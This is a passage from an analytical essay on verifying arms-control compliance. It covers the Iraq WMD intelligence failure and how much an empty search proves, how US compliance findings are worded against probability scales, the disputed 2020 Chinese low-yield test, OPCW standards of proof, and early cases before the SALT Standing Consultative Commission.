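| Biological weapons | All key parts of the programme active; mobile plants | No sign of a programme after 1996; no mobile plants |
| Uranium from Africa | Several unconfirmed reports | No evidence of attempts to buy it after 1991 |
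| Missiles | Range above 150 km | Range above 150 km |

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had wanted to keep the ability to restart his weapons programmes once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, and that he had been reluctant to show how weak he was, largely because he feared Iran.

Some officials were slow to accept the results. A joint evaluation by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, now in a National Security Archive document collection, identified two trailers that troops had found in Iraq as mobile biological weapons plants. The Survey Group concluded that they made hydrogen for weather balloons. In August 2003 the CIA's director, Tenet (2003), still wrote, "We stand by the judgments in the NIE."

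In March 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments, the Arms Control Association reported. According to extracts reproduced by OnTheIssues, the commission blamed the nuclear error chiefly on misreading the tubes and the biological error on relying heavily on Curveball. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

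The Butler review found similar faults in Britain. The government's public dossier of September 2002 went to the outer limits of what the intelligence could support, and readers could not see how thin that intelligence was. But Butler thought Britain had reasonable grounds, independent of the forged documents, for believing that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, although the Survey Group found no evidence that it had.

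### How much an empty search proves

Inspectors can prove that a weapon exists by finding it, but not that a large country has none. The political scientist Jervis (2017) writes in *The mother of all post-mortems* that more inspections "never could have definitively shown" that Saddam had disarmed. They could still have made it much more likely.

If a search of an innocent state would certainly find nothing, the likelihood ratio of an empty search is the chance that the search would have missed a real programme. The table shows the results for three levels of initial belief.

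| Chance that the search would have found a real programme | Belief after an empty search, starting from 70% | Starting from 90% | Starting from 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 54% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 19% | 47% | 91% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% | 50% |

If the Yinhe had been carrying tens of tons of the chemicals, the inspection at Dammam would probably have had close to a 99% chance of finding them. The chance of detection in Iraq is much harder to estimate. Suppose that each of 100 visits had a 3% chance of uncovering a weapons programme if one existed. If the visits were independent, all 100 would miss it only about 5% of the time, so someone who was 90% confident that Iraq had a programme should become only 30% confident after 100 visits found nothing. If Iraq had a method of concealment that defeated every visit, the hundredth visit would add no evidence beyond the first.

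Analysts who believe a state is skilled at concealment can therefore give little weight to an empty search, but they cannot treat it as evidence of guilt. Unless a search is misleading, it comes up empty at least as often in an innocent state as in a guilty one. Analysts who took the lack of findings as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons had already assumed that it had them.

When inspectors meet locked doors and frightened witnesses, the estimated odds of a violation should rise, because guilty states obstruct inspectors more often than innocent ones do. How much they should rise depends on how many other reasons the state might have to obstruct. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had forbidden weapons, and, like any dictator, he had many secrets unrelated to them. Obstruction that would be strong evidence of a violation in most countries was therefore weaker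 evidence in Iraq.

### Pressure from above

Many critics blame political pressure for the mistaken estimates on Iraq. Rovner (2012), of the US Naval War College, argues that it led the agencies to present worst-case scenarios as their estimates. The Senate committee and the 2005 commission found no evidence that pressure had changed analysts' conclusions. However, SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission's admission that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence". Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objects that the commission, which recommended pushing the agencies harder, could not know whether the White House had already pushed them too hard.

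Pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought Iraq had kept some forbidden weapons, and Blix later admitted that he had privately thought so too. American and British analysts also reported that Saddam had minimal ties with terrorists, though their leaders would have welcomed a different answer. Pressure explains the public documents much better. According to Jervis, leaders in both countries pushed their agencies into publishing reports and exaggerated the case.

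Iraq's past conduct explains more of the original error. Iraq had used poison gas in the 1980s and lied to inspectors in the 1990s, so any sensible analyst would have started from a high probability of violation. But this prior belief also determined how analysts read the new evidence. They interpreted the tubes as centrifuge parts because they expected a nuclear programme, and then counted Iraq's record twice by treating the tubes as evidence for that programme.

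History and concealment do not easily explain why the agencies did not reconsider in early 2003. Jervis is puzzled that neither the American nor the British services revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating and inspectors still found no weapons programmes. He concluded from his study of the American side that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers knew the war would come whatever they said, and "essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work". He offers the same explanation for Britain only as a conjecture. If he is right, politics damaged the analysis most after the estimate was finished.

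### Was the inference reasonable?

Jervis wrote the best-known defence of the analysts. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) he reviewed the American and British inquiries, and he later expanded the argument in a book. He accepts that the agencies expressed too much certainty, failed to examine their assumptions and trusted weak sources. But he thinks the most plausible reading of the evidence in 2002 was that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Hardly anyone had proposed the true explanation, that Saddam had disarmed and was risking his rule by hiding it. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less sure but would not have changed their conclusion.

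He also warns against judging the analysis by its result. If Saddam had had active programmes, few people would have noticed the same mistakes.

The dissents count against Jervis on the nuclear question. The State Department's analysts saw the same evidence as everyone else and found no compelling case for a revived programme. They reached this view by asking how well each fact fitted the rival explanation, so they were not just lucky. But they recorded no comparable dissent on chemical and biological weapons, where Jervis's defence is stronger. The nuclear case was the most frightening part of the public argument for war, but George Tenet told The New York Times he had made clear to the White House that it was the weaker one.

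A further objection is that a judgement can be reasonable in October and unreasonable in March. Jervis's distinction between the inference and its certainty matters most here. Suppose the inspections had a 90% chance of finding a real programme. An analyst who began at 70% should have ended at 19%, while one who began at 99% would still have been at 91%. Excessive certainty in the autumn made the winter's evidence almost worthless to the people who held it. (American agencies later adopted stricter rules for stating their confidence.)

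### What followed from the error and what from the war

More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting after it. These deaths resulted from the decision to invade and the way the occupation went, and there would not have been fewer of them if troops had found a store of nerve gas.

The estimate did not call for an invasion, as Paul Pillar, formerly the agencies' senior analyst for the Middle East, points out in an article discussed in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). The agencies had judged that Saddam was unlikely to use his supposed weapons against the United States or give them to terrorists unless the Americans invaded. A president who believed everything the estimate said about the weapons could have concluded that attacking was the most dangerous option. E-International Relations' *Why Did ‘Intelligence’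 Fail Britain and America in Iraq?* quotes Jervis as saying that the intelligence failure did not cause the invasion, because the administration had already decided to invade and no new information would have changed that decision.

This argument is persuasive for the White House but less so for its allies. The British government needed a legal case for war, which depended on Iraq being in breach of its disarmament obligations. Jervis doubts that Tony Blair could have gone to war without a favourable legal opinion, and he says that American leaders regarded British support as vital. An honest statement of the uncertainty might have lost them that support, or at least made it harder to refuse Blix his extra months.

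The loss of trust in intelligence followed more directly from the error and from the way leaders had presented it. In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas near Damascus. The British government had good evidence of an attack, but the House of Commons voted against military action after speakers on both sides of the debate brought up Iraq. Members also had other reasons for caution, so nobody can say how many votes the false alarm over Iraq changed.

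The war also weakened the incentive to comply. Bush and Blair believed that Saddam would never disarm and that only removing him would solve the problem. As Jervis points out, they made little effort to assure him that he would survive and see sanctions lifted if he gave up his weapons. Iraq had already destroyed them, but the invasion overthrew its government anyway.

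## How governments word compliance findings and what proof they ask for

The 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq included confidence levels for its judgments, but the public version omitted them. The United States faces a similar decision about how much doubt to express every spring, when it publishes findings on other states' compliance.

### From intelligence to a legal judgement

Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the President to send Congress a report on arms control by 15 April each year. The report must assess American conduct as well as other countries'. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, explains how the government reaches a finding. Intelligence agencies supply the facts. The State Department contributes legal and policy expertise and writes the text. It needs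 the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence but only has to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The drafters compare the exact wording of an obligation with what they know of the state's conduct, including anything the state has told them. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

In the 1970s the same kind of work led to a private decision. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), interagency groups passed their recommendations to the President, who decided whether to raise a matter with the Soviet Union. An annual report gives the President less freedom, because Congress expects an answer even when the President would rather keep quiet.

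The department also assesses American compliance, and found that the United States had met all its obligations in 2024. It wrote that it reviews other countries' legitimate complaints "to confirm" that American actions complied, a description it does not use for its reviews of other states.

### From "likely violation" to "compliance concern"

The Reagan administration sent Congress its first report on Soviet non-compliance in January 1984. The State Department's edition of National Security Decision Directive 260 contains the findings for the report of early 1987. All but one of the examples below concern the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

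| Soviet activity | Wording of the finding |
| --- | --- |
| Large radar at Krasnoyarsk | "constitutes a violation" |
| Air-defence radars running during tests of anti-missile systems | Evidence "insufficient fully to assess compliance", but the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the treaty |
| Nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit | "likely violation" |
| Anti-missile components that crews could move | Evidence "ambiguous"; a "potential violation" |
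| Rapid reloading of anti-missile launchers | "an ambiguous situation" |
| Anti-aircraft missiles that might stop ballistic missiles | Evidence "insufficient to assess compliance" |

The directive does not define or rank these terms. "Potential violation" could mean that the evidence was thin, or that the activity would become illegal if it went further. The finding on air-defence radars is odder, because it describes the evidence as insufficient but a violation as probable, and in several cases perhaps "highly probable". These two judgements are consistent only if they concern different questions.

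The same directive shows how a government can maintain a finding after the evidence for it has weakened. It reported no confirmed yellow rain attacks during 1986 and said that studies of continuing reports had produced no positive results, yet it concluded that there was "no basis for amending" the earlier charge. But the failure to confirm new reports was a reason to doubt similar older ones. Because the government treated each compliance report as an amendment to the last, it kept earlier charges by default and needed new evidence to drop them.

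New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), a review of American findings since 1984, argues that Moscow's conduct worsened and improved with the international climate. American officials may also have been more willing to call something a violation when that climate was bad.

The 2025 edition defines a "violation" as an act or omission that the United States "has determined" to be contrary to a binding obligation. It uses "compliance concern" when the United States has reason to believe a state may not have complied but "factual or legal uncertainty remains". For example, it describes North Korea as "in violation" of the Biological Weapons Convention, while Iran's activities "raise concerns". For political promises, which are not legally binding, the report uses "adherence" instead of "compliance".

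Words of probability now mostly qualify factual claims, such as that North Korea "probably is capable" of putting germ weapons into sprayers. This is clearer than calling something a "likely violation". However, a "compliance concern" can still be about the facts, the law or both, and the department does not say how sure it must be before it determines that a violation occurred.

A compliance finding can depend as much on how terms are defined as on the evidence. The United States defines a state biological weapons programme as an effort that the country's leaders have approved. It says it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered their scientists to keep the option of making such weapons, which helps to explain why it reports only "concerns" about Iran.

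### What one adjective can hide

The phrase "likely violation" combines a judgement about what happened with a judgement about what the treaty forbids. It also does not indicate how good the evidence is.

Clear evidence of what a country did does not always settle whether it violated an agreement, because the parties may disagree about the terms. In 1975 American intelligence established that the Soviet Union was replacing a missile of 69 cubic metres with one of about 100. The United States had declared in 1972 that it would count anything much larger than the older missile as "heavy", a category that the two countries' agreement restricted. The Soviet negotiators had never accepted that definition, and the State Department concluded in 1978 that the new missile was not a violation.

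Suppose a government is 80% sure that a state carried out an activity and 70% sure that the treaty forbids it. If these judgements are independent, the probability of a violation is 56%. A government that is certain of the law but only 56% sure of the facts reaches the same figure. The first government could make progress by asking its lawyers to settle the treaty's meaning with the other side, while the second mainly needs more data.

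The quality of the evidence determines how much a judgement could still change. An estimate of 60% from one seismometer might fall to 10% or rise to 95% when a second station reports, which is a good reason to postpone an accusation. An estimate of 60% from 20 well-calibrated stations probably won't change much, but the word "probable" fits both estimates.

### Putting numbers on words

Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952, tried to give fixed meanings to words that express likelihood. A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

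In 1964 Sherman Kent published a scale that matched words such as "probable" to percentages, but it never became compulsory. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, has included such a scale since 2015.

| Term in Directive 203 | Probability | Nearest term on Kent's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not, 2–12% |
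| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not, 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even, 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable, 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain, 87–99% |

The directive treats confidence in the evidence as separate from likelihood. It forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

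A scale helps only if readers know it. In a 1970s experiment, 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in how they expressed probability. The officers largely agreed on what "better than even" meant but disagreed widely about words such as "probably". In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and her colleagues tested the terms of Directive 203 on 924 people. Without the official numbers, readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time. A link to the full table barely helped, but printing the range in brackets after the word raised the match rate to 66%.

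If analysts use the scale accurately, between 20% and 45% of the things they call probable are false. By the rule in the first section, a government should make an accusation when the probability of a violation is above 50% if a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, above 75% if it is three times as bad, and above 90% if it is nine times as bad. A minister with a threshold of 75% cannot tell from the word "probable" whether the probability is above it.

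Directive 203 covers the intelligence agencies' analysis. The State Department's compliance report does not print a probability beside any of its findings.

### Very low-yield tests by Russia and China

The 1996 test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but Russia, China and the United States have all signed it and say they are observing testing moratoria. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", which forbids any supercritical experiment, meaning one with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, even if it releases very little energy. Such experiments are sometimes called hydronuclear tests (VCDNP, 2026). Subcritical experiments, such as those Russia said it was conducting in 1997, are legal.

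In May 2019, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Two weeks later, his agency dropped the "probably" and said the U.S. government had assessed that Russian tests had produced a nuclear yield. Russia denied the accusation.

The charge against China was vaguer at first. The compliance report of August 2019 said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". This wording also covers legal experiments, so it could be true even if China had done nothing wrong. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020) points out that the next edition raised concerns about China but found no violation, although some of the press reported it as if it had.

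By April 2025 the report said earlier editions had assessed that Russia "has conducted supercritical nuclear weapons tests" since 1996. It listed this as a compliance concern under the 150-kiloton treaty, which obliges Russia to give notice of its tests. The moratorium is only a political commitment, so breaking it would be a failure of adherence. The report identified no new issue with China, which is not a party to the 150-kiloton treaty, but said the United States "remains concerned".

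On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". He dated one to 22 June 2020 and said China had hidden it by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted that the compliance report published ten months before the speech had not mentioned the alleged test.

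On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the Lop Nur test site. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Six days later, in a Geneva speech reported by Newsday, he called it "a probable explosion". On the scale of Directive 203, the first statement implies a probability of at least 80%, and the second implies 55% to 80%.

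China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the international network that includes Makanchi. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day in question. On 17 February, however, CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given. The network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so its data could not show what had caused them.

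Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd's first statement left the events out. By the time he mentioned them, China's ambassador in Vienna had already cited that statement to refute the charge, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) reported. The statement was hardly evidence for either side, because the network would probably have reported no identifiable test whether or not China had set off an explosion that looked from outside like 10 tonnes.

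NORSAR, the Norwegian centre that had doubted the usual explanation of the Kara Sea event, also found the signal. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, which fits an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could not locate the source precisely and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR he did not think there was "really strong conclusive evidence". The Kara Sea event supports his caution, because NORSAR's scientists had shown then how much the ratio of P to S waves could vary between neighbouring sensors.

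NORSAR estimated that the events were equivalent to explosions of 3 to 15 tonnes. Liang cites an American scientific panel that found decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used decoupling, the true yield would have been between 60 and 600 tonnes.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, multiplies the State Department's yield estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40, on the assumption that China set off the explosion in a cavity to muffle it (decoupling). The paper argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tons is too much for a permitted experiment, so the explosion was probably nuclear. This reasoning is circular, because the only grounds for assuming decoupling is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without decoupling, the yield stays at 10 tons, which ordinary explosives can produce.

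SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing, and places the event beneath the test site. The CTBTO's two published positions are 59 km apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 km from the site. If the positions are accurate, the second event was not the collapse of a cavity left by the first, and neither happened at Lop Nur. A collapse is possible if the positions are wrong by tens of kilometres, as they may be for such weak signals, but they cannot show that it happened under the site.

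SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but still thinks governments should take the charge seriously. It points to new tunnels and boreholes at Lop Nur, but acknowledges similar construction at the American and Russian sites. China also has a motive, because it carried out only 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

American officials may have evidence that they have not published. UNITED24 Media, citing the *Washington Post* of 9 March, reported that American intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very low-yield tests. Unpublished evidence could explain why Yeaw was more confident than Dando. Suppose that an explosion is eight times as likely as an earthquake to produce a signal like this one. An outsider who thinks that one in 100 small tremors in the region is a hidden test should then put the probability of a test at about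 7%. An official whose secret sources had already raised the probability to one in three should put it at 80%. Most of the difference comes from the step from one in 100 to one in three, which outsiders cannot check.

No other government confirmed the charge in the days after the speech, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* says that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations against China and Russia.

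Even if the treaty were in force, an inspection might not settle the matter, because the inspected area may be at most 50 km across and could not include both locations the CTBTO gave. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* reported that the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The results should help scientists interpret signals like those of June 2020, but the experiment took place almost eight months after the accusation.

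### "Reasonable grounds to believe"

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, states its standard of proof and assigns separate questions to separate teams. After an attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, its Fact-Finding Mission was authorised to determine only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In March 2019 it reported "reasonable grounds" for concluding that someone had, probably with chlorine. The Investigation and Identification Team then investigated who was responsible. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people it could name.

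Member states decide on the consequences. In April 2021, after earlier findings against Syria by the same team, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend the country's voting rights in the organisation.

This standard applies only to the facts, and others decide the penalty, so it avoids some of the confusion in a "likely violation". But it has no official probability attached. Judges at the International Criminal Court use the same phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, and they require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The phrase also doesn't show how far the evidence exceeded the standard. An earlier panel, which the OPCW ran jointly with the United Nations, told readers more by grading its evidence on Syria from "sufficient" to "overwhelming".

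Even with a stated standard of proof, Syria and Russia rejected the findings, and two former OPCW inspectors publicly disputed the report on Douma. But critics could compare the published evidence with the standard, which they cannot do when an American finding rests on a secret annex.

### Whether to publish an uncertain finding

Legislators have to vote on treaties and weapons budgets before the evidence is complete, and if a government withheld every uncertain finding, they would think there was no cause for concern. Publication also lets outsiders check a charge. NORSAR used the date and time that American officials had given and published its doubts 13 days after DiNanno's speech. Reagan's directive had another purpose, to keep up pressure on the Soviet Union to correct its conduct.

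The most practical objection is that qualifications disappear as a finding spreads. A "concern" becomes a violation in a headline, and the accused state has to answer a charge that nobody has formally made. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report for assigning blame on little evidence while the administration was leaving arms control agreements. By contrast, Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a more thorough analysis. Both complaints are reasonable when a report gives a broad category and withholds most of the evidence.

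A published finding can also justify actions that are hard to reverse. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. RFE/RL quotes Yeaw as saying that if adversaries test and the United States does not, the United States is at "an intolerable disadvantage". If the June 2020 event was an earthquake, an American test in response would be answering a test that never happened. Russia and China might then test openly, and SWP thinks they would gain more from new tests than the United States would.

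Governments could reduce these risks without keeping their findings secret. They could give a probability for each disputed fact, state separately how they interpret the treaty, and release data that do not expose a source. The recording from Makanchi came from an international network, so officials could have cited it on the day they made the charge instead of 11 days later.

As a precaution against its own mistakes, the Reagan administration included in the 1987 public report only issues it had already raised with the Soviet Union. This gave Moscow at least a chance to explain itself before the accusations were published.

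## Raising doubts in private: the Standing Consultative Commission and its successors

The Soviet Union could answer American doubts in the joint Standing Consultative Commission, which had met privately in Geneva since 1973. The commission grew out of the two SALT I agreements of 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspectors, so each side had to judge the other mainly from satellites and other national technical means, and both expected misunderstandings. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) described the commission's task as resolving problems "which would inevitably arise". By 1979, when SALT II was before the Senate, officials had changed this to problems "which might possibly arise".

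Much of the public record of the early cases comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the censored transcript of a secret hearing. The witnesses included Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, and Robert Buchheim, who succeeded him. The committee also reprinted a July 1979 State Department report on the questions each side had raised.

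### How a question reached the other side

The ABM Treaty had the commission consider both questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second category allowed a government to ask about a strange building without calling it a violation. The commission met at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session.

The Commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish, though Graybeal said the negotiators had made clear that neither commissioner could veto his government's decision to go public. Both sides took the privacy rule seriously. The minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) describe a session that ended at 3:15 in the morning, after the commissioners had initialled new rules for dismantling weapons. They agreed to tell the press how long they had met but not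 at what hour, to avoid speculation.

In Washington, a question began with an intelligence report. A working group from several agencies compared the report with the treaty text, a higher committee reviewed the options if necessary, and the President decided whether to ask. An intelligence officer on the delegation made sure the wording did not reveal how the United States had obtained its information. Buchheim told the senators that the government should drop a question if it was trivial, would expose a source, or would take up more intelligence equipment than it was worth. Otherwise, he thought the government had to decide case by case.

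Some alarms were resolved before the United States raised them at the Commission in Geneva. In 1975 American analysts examined signs that Soviet lasers might have blinded some of their satellites. They traced the light to large fires along broken gas pipelines, so the United States had no question to put to the Soviets. The press still later reported the blinding as a Soviet violation, and officials had to explain the fires in public.

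Everard writes in the thesis *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* that Soviet delegates arrived with prepared statements and could not discuss anything outside their instructions. They referred new questions to Moscow, and Graybeal judged from the replies that the sensitive questions reached the Politburo.

The commission could not rule on who was at fault or order anyone to stop. Each government decided for itself when to close a question, and could reopen it later. A government might close a question because the activity had ended, because new intelligence supported the explanation, or because the two sides had agreed on a clearer rule.

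### Silos, a radar and some shelters

**Launch-control silos.** In 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design at several missile bases. The 1972 agreement banned new silos for intercontinental missiles, so these would have been a plain violation if they were meant to hold missiles. The Soviet Union replied that they were hardened posts for controlling launches. The United States kept the question open through 1975 and 1976 while it collected more intelligence, and closed it early in 1977 because the Soviet Union was using the silos as it had said. Outsiders could test the Soviet explanation over time, since the longer a silo went without a missile, the less likely it was to be a launcher.

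The ABM Treaty banned testing anti-aircraft radars "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise turn its air defences into a nationwide missile defence. During 1973 and 1974, American observers saw signs that a radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was following long-range missiles in flight. The tracking might have been meant to help upgrade the SA-5, or only to measure the missiles' paths for the test engineers. The United States had declared in 1972 that it would not object to the second use. The Soviet side denied any forbidden test and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of radars for such measurements. The tracking stopped soon afterwards.

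The Soviet Union might have stopped the activity because it was guilty and had been noticed, or simply to avoid trouble, so the halt proved little. There was better evidence of innocence in the SA-5 itself, since upgrading it for missile defence would have required extensive, visible changes to the rest of the system, and nobody saw any. But the State Department had also considered that the Soviet Union might be collecting data for an entirely new missile defence, which the lack of changes to the SA-5 could not rule out.

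The commission returned to the subject for years. In June 1985 the two sides signed an understanding that limited one kind of simultaneous operation of air-defence and missile-defence equipment. By that autumn, according to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), American intelligence had seen no further cases of that kind, although two other kinds continued.

**Late dismantling.** The Soviet Union could put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it scrapped older launchers in exchange. Under rules initialled in 1974, crews had to remove the missiles, silo doors and launch tubes, then leave each silo open for six months, which gave satellites time to photograph it. They had to finish dismantling within four months of the new submarine's first sea trial.

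By early 1976 the Soviet Union had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. American officials were preparing to complain when the Soviet side admitted the delay. It promised to catch up by 1 June and agreed to send no more of the new submarines on sea trials until it had. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises.

Four days before the hearing, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the Soviet assurance in June was a lie and that the work was not finished until October. The State Department mentioned "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites after June, but said that none of the launchers could fire a missile or be restored quickly. Anderson may have counted those sites as unfinished. The committee published the testimony on this point with deletions, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

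Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that in 1975 his agency had expected the Soviet Union to report being six launchers over the 740 mark. The Soviet Union reported being 23 over, and the CIA then found that the higher figure was correct. The Soviet Union had already begun to dismantle 34 old launchers to compensate. A state that is hiding violations has little reason to report a worse figure than the other side has found.

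**The Minuteman shelters.** The Soviet Union complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather while they worked. Before 1973 the shelters covered at most 700 square feet, but the new ones covered about 2,700. The Soviets said these hid the silos from their satellites and so broke the ban on deliberate concealment. The United States answered that the shelters were only for protection from the weather.

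Both could be right, because a roof blocks a satellite's view whatever its purpose. The agreement exempted existing construction practices, but shelters almost four times as large were hard to describe as an existing practice. In 1977 the United States cut their size by nearly half without admitting a violation. The Soviet side said they still interfered with verification. In May 1979 the United States stopped using them, and the SALT II treaty, signed the next month, came with an understanding that neither side would put such shelters over its silos.

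Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint of his time. Buchheim said the Soviet side insisted on raising about as many topics as the Americans did, and some of its questions seem to have served mainly to keep the numbers even. Those questions were still useful, because American officials got practice in giving the kind of answer they wanted from Moscow.

| Asked by | Question | Answer | Outcome |
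| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Does a new missile-defence radar on Kamchatka create an unapproved test range? | The range already existed in 1972 | The two sides agreed which Soviet ranges counted |
| United States | Why is there a net over a test silo? | The agreement does not apply to it | The Soviet side removed the net |
| Soviet Union | Could the United States reuse 177 old Atlas and Titan launchers? | They were out of service by the end of 1966 and could not be restored easily | SALT II exempted them |
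| Soviet Union | Is a radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, part of a missile defence? | It is for early warning, tracking objects in space and verification | The United States believed it had removed the concern |
| Soviet Union | Did the United States properly dismantle a missile-defence site in Montana? | American officials showed photographs from before and after | Apparently resolved |

### Did the commission bury violations?

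Opponents of SALT II thought violations were referred to the commission and then forgotten. Melvin Laird, Nixon's former defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" broken its agreements. Senator Gordon Humphrey complained that the launch-control silos had appeared in 1970, that the United States had not asked about them until 1973, and that it had then taken until 1977 merely to accept the Soviet position.

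Everard answers that the United States had known of the early silos by 1972 and had wrongly counted them as missile silos, and that it asked about the new ones within three to six months of finding them. Graybeal, however, testified that compliance questions first came up in the commission in early 1975, so if Washington asked in 1973, it probably used another channel. Accepting the Soviet position was right if that position was true, and Humphrey's complaint gives no reason to think it was false.

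Graybeal and Buchheim were defending their own work, but they gave specific reasons for privacy. Graybeal said it allowed the two sides to clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders concluded that the agreements were "coming unglued". He also warned against rushing, saying that an official eager to kick the Russians may have "a soft toe" and should think several moves ahead, including about which American programmes the Soviet side might question in return. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate the word "cheating" in private, where it did come up, but that their pride made them react badly to hearing it in public, as he would too.

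Buchheim later summarized the record for the committee, writing that in every case either the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or new information had allayed American concerns. New information can show that an alarm was false, but stopping the practice leaves open whether it was a violation. A government that counts both outcomes as "resolved" will learn little about how often the other side cheats.

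Graybeal said he knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements themselves, but he called the late dismantling a clear violation of the commission's procedures. Senator Edmund Muskie doubted the distinction, because the procedures existed to put the agreement into practice and Graybeal had said they were legally binding. The military effect was small. Witnesses said the launchers could no longer be used, so the Soviet Union never had more working launchers than it was allowed.

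Private questions spare an innocent state much of the harm of a false alarm, but they can also reduce the penalty for a guilty one. In the inspection game, if a state that is caught loses only a tenth of what it would have gained by cheating undetected, an inspector must detect at least 91% of violations to deter it, even when false alarms do no harm. A private question therefore deters cheating only if something worse can follow. Graybeal had this in mind when he said that the United States could always lay its pictures on the table, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis. An early question also limits what a cheat can gain, since a state that has to stop after a few tests learns little.

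Secrecy also made the record hard to check. Congressional committees received the commission's understandings but not its minutes, or those of the group that chose which questions to raise. Senator John Glenn feared that a government that had spent months selling a treaty would not want to report violations of it. Graybeal replied that unresolved doubts would fester and destroy the treaty, so its supporters had the most reason to raise them early. Both incentives are real, but without a list of the questions officials had decided not to ask, the senators could not tell which was stronger.

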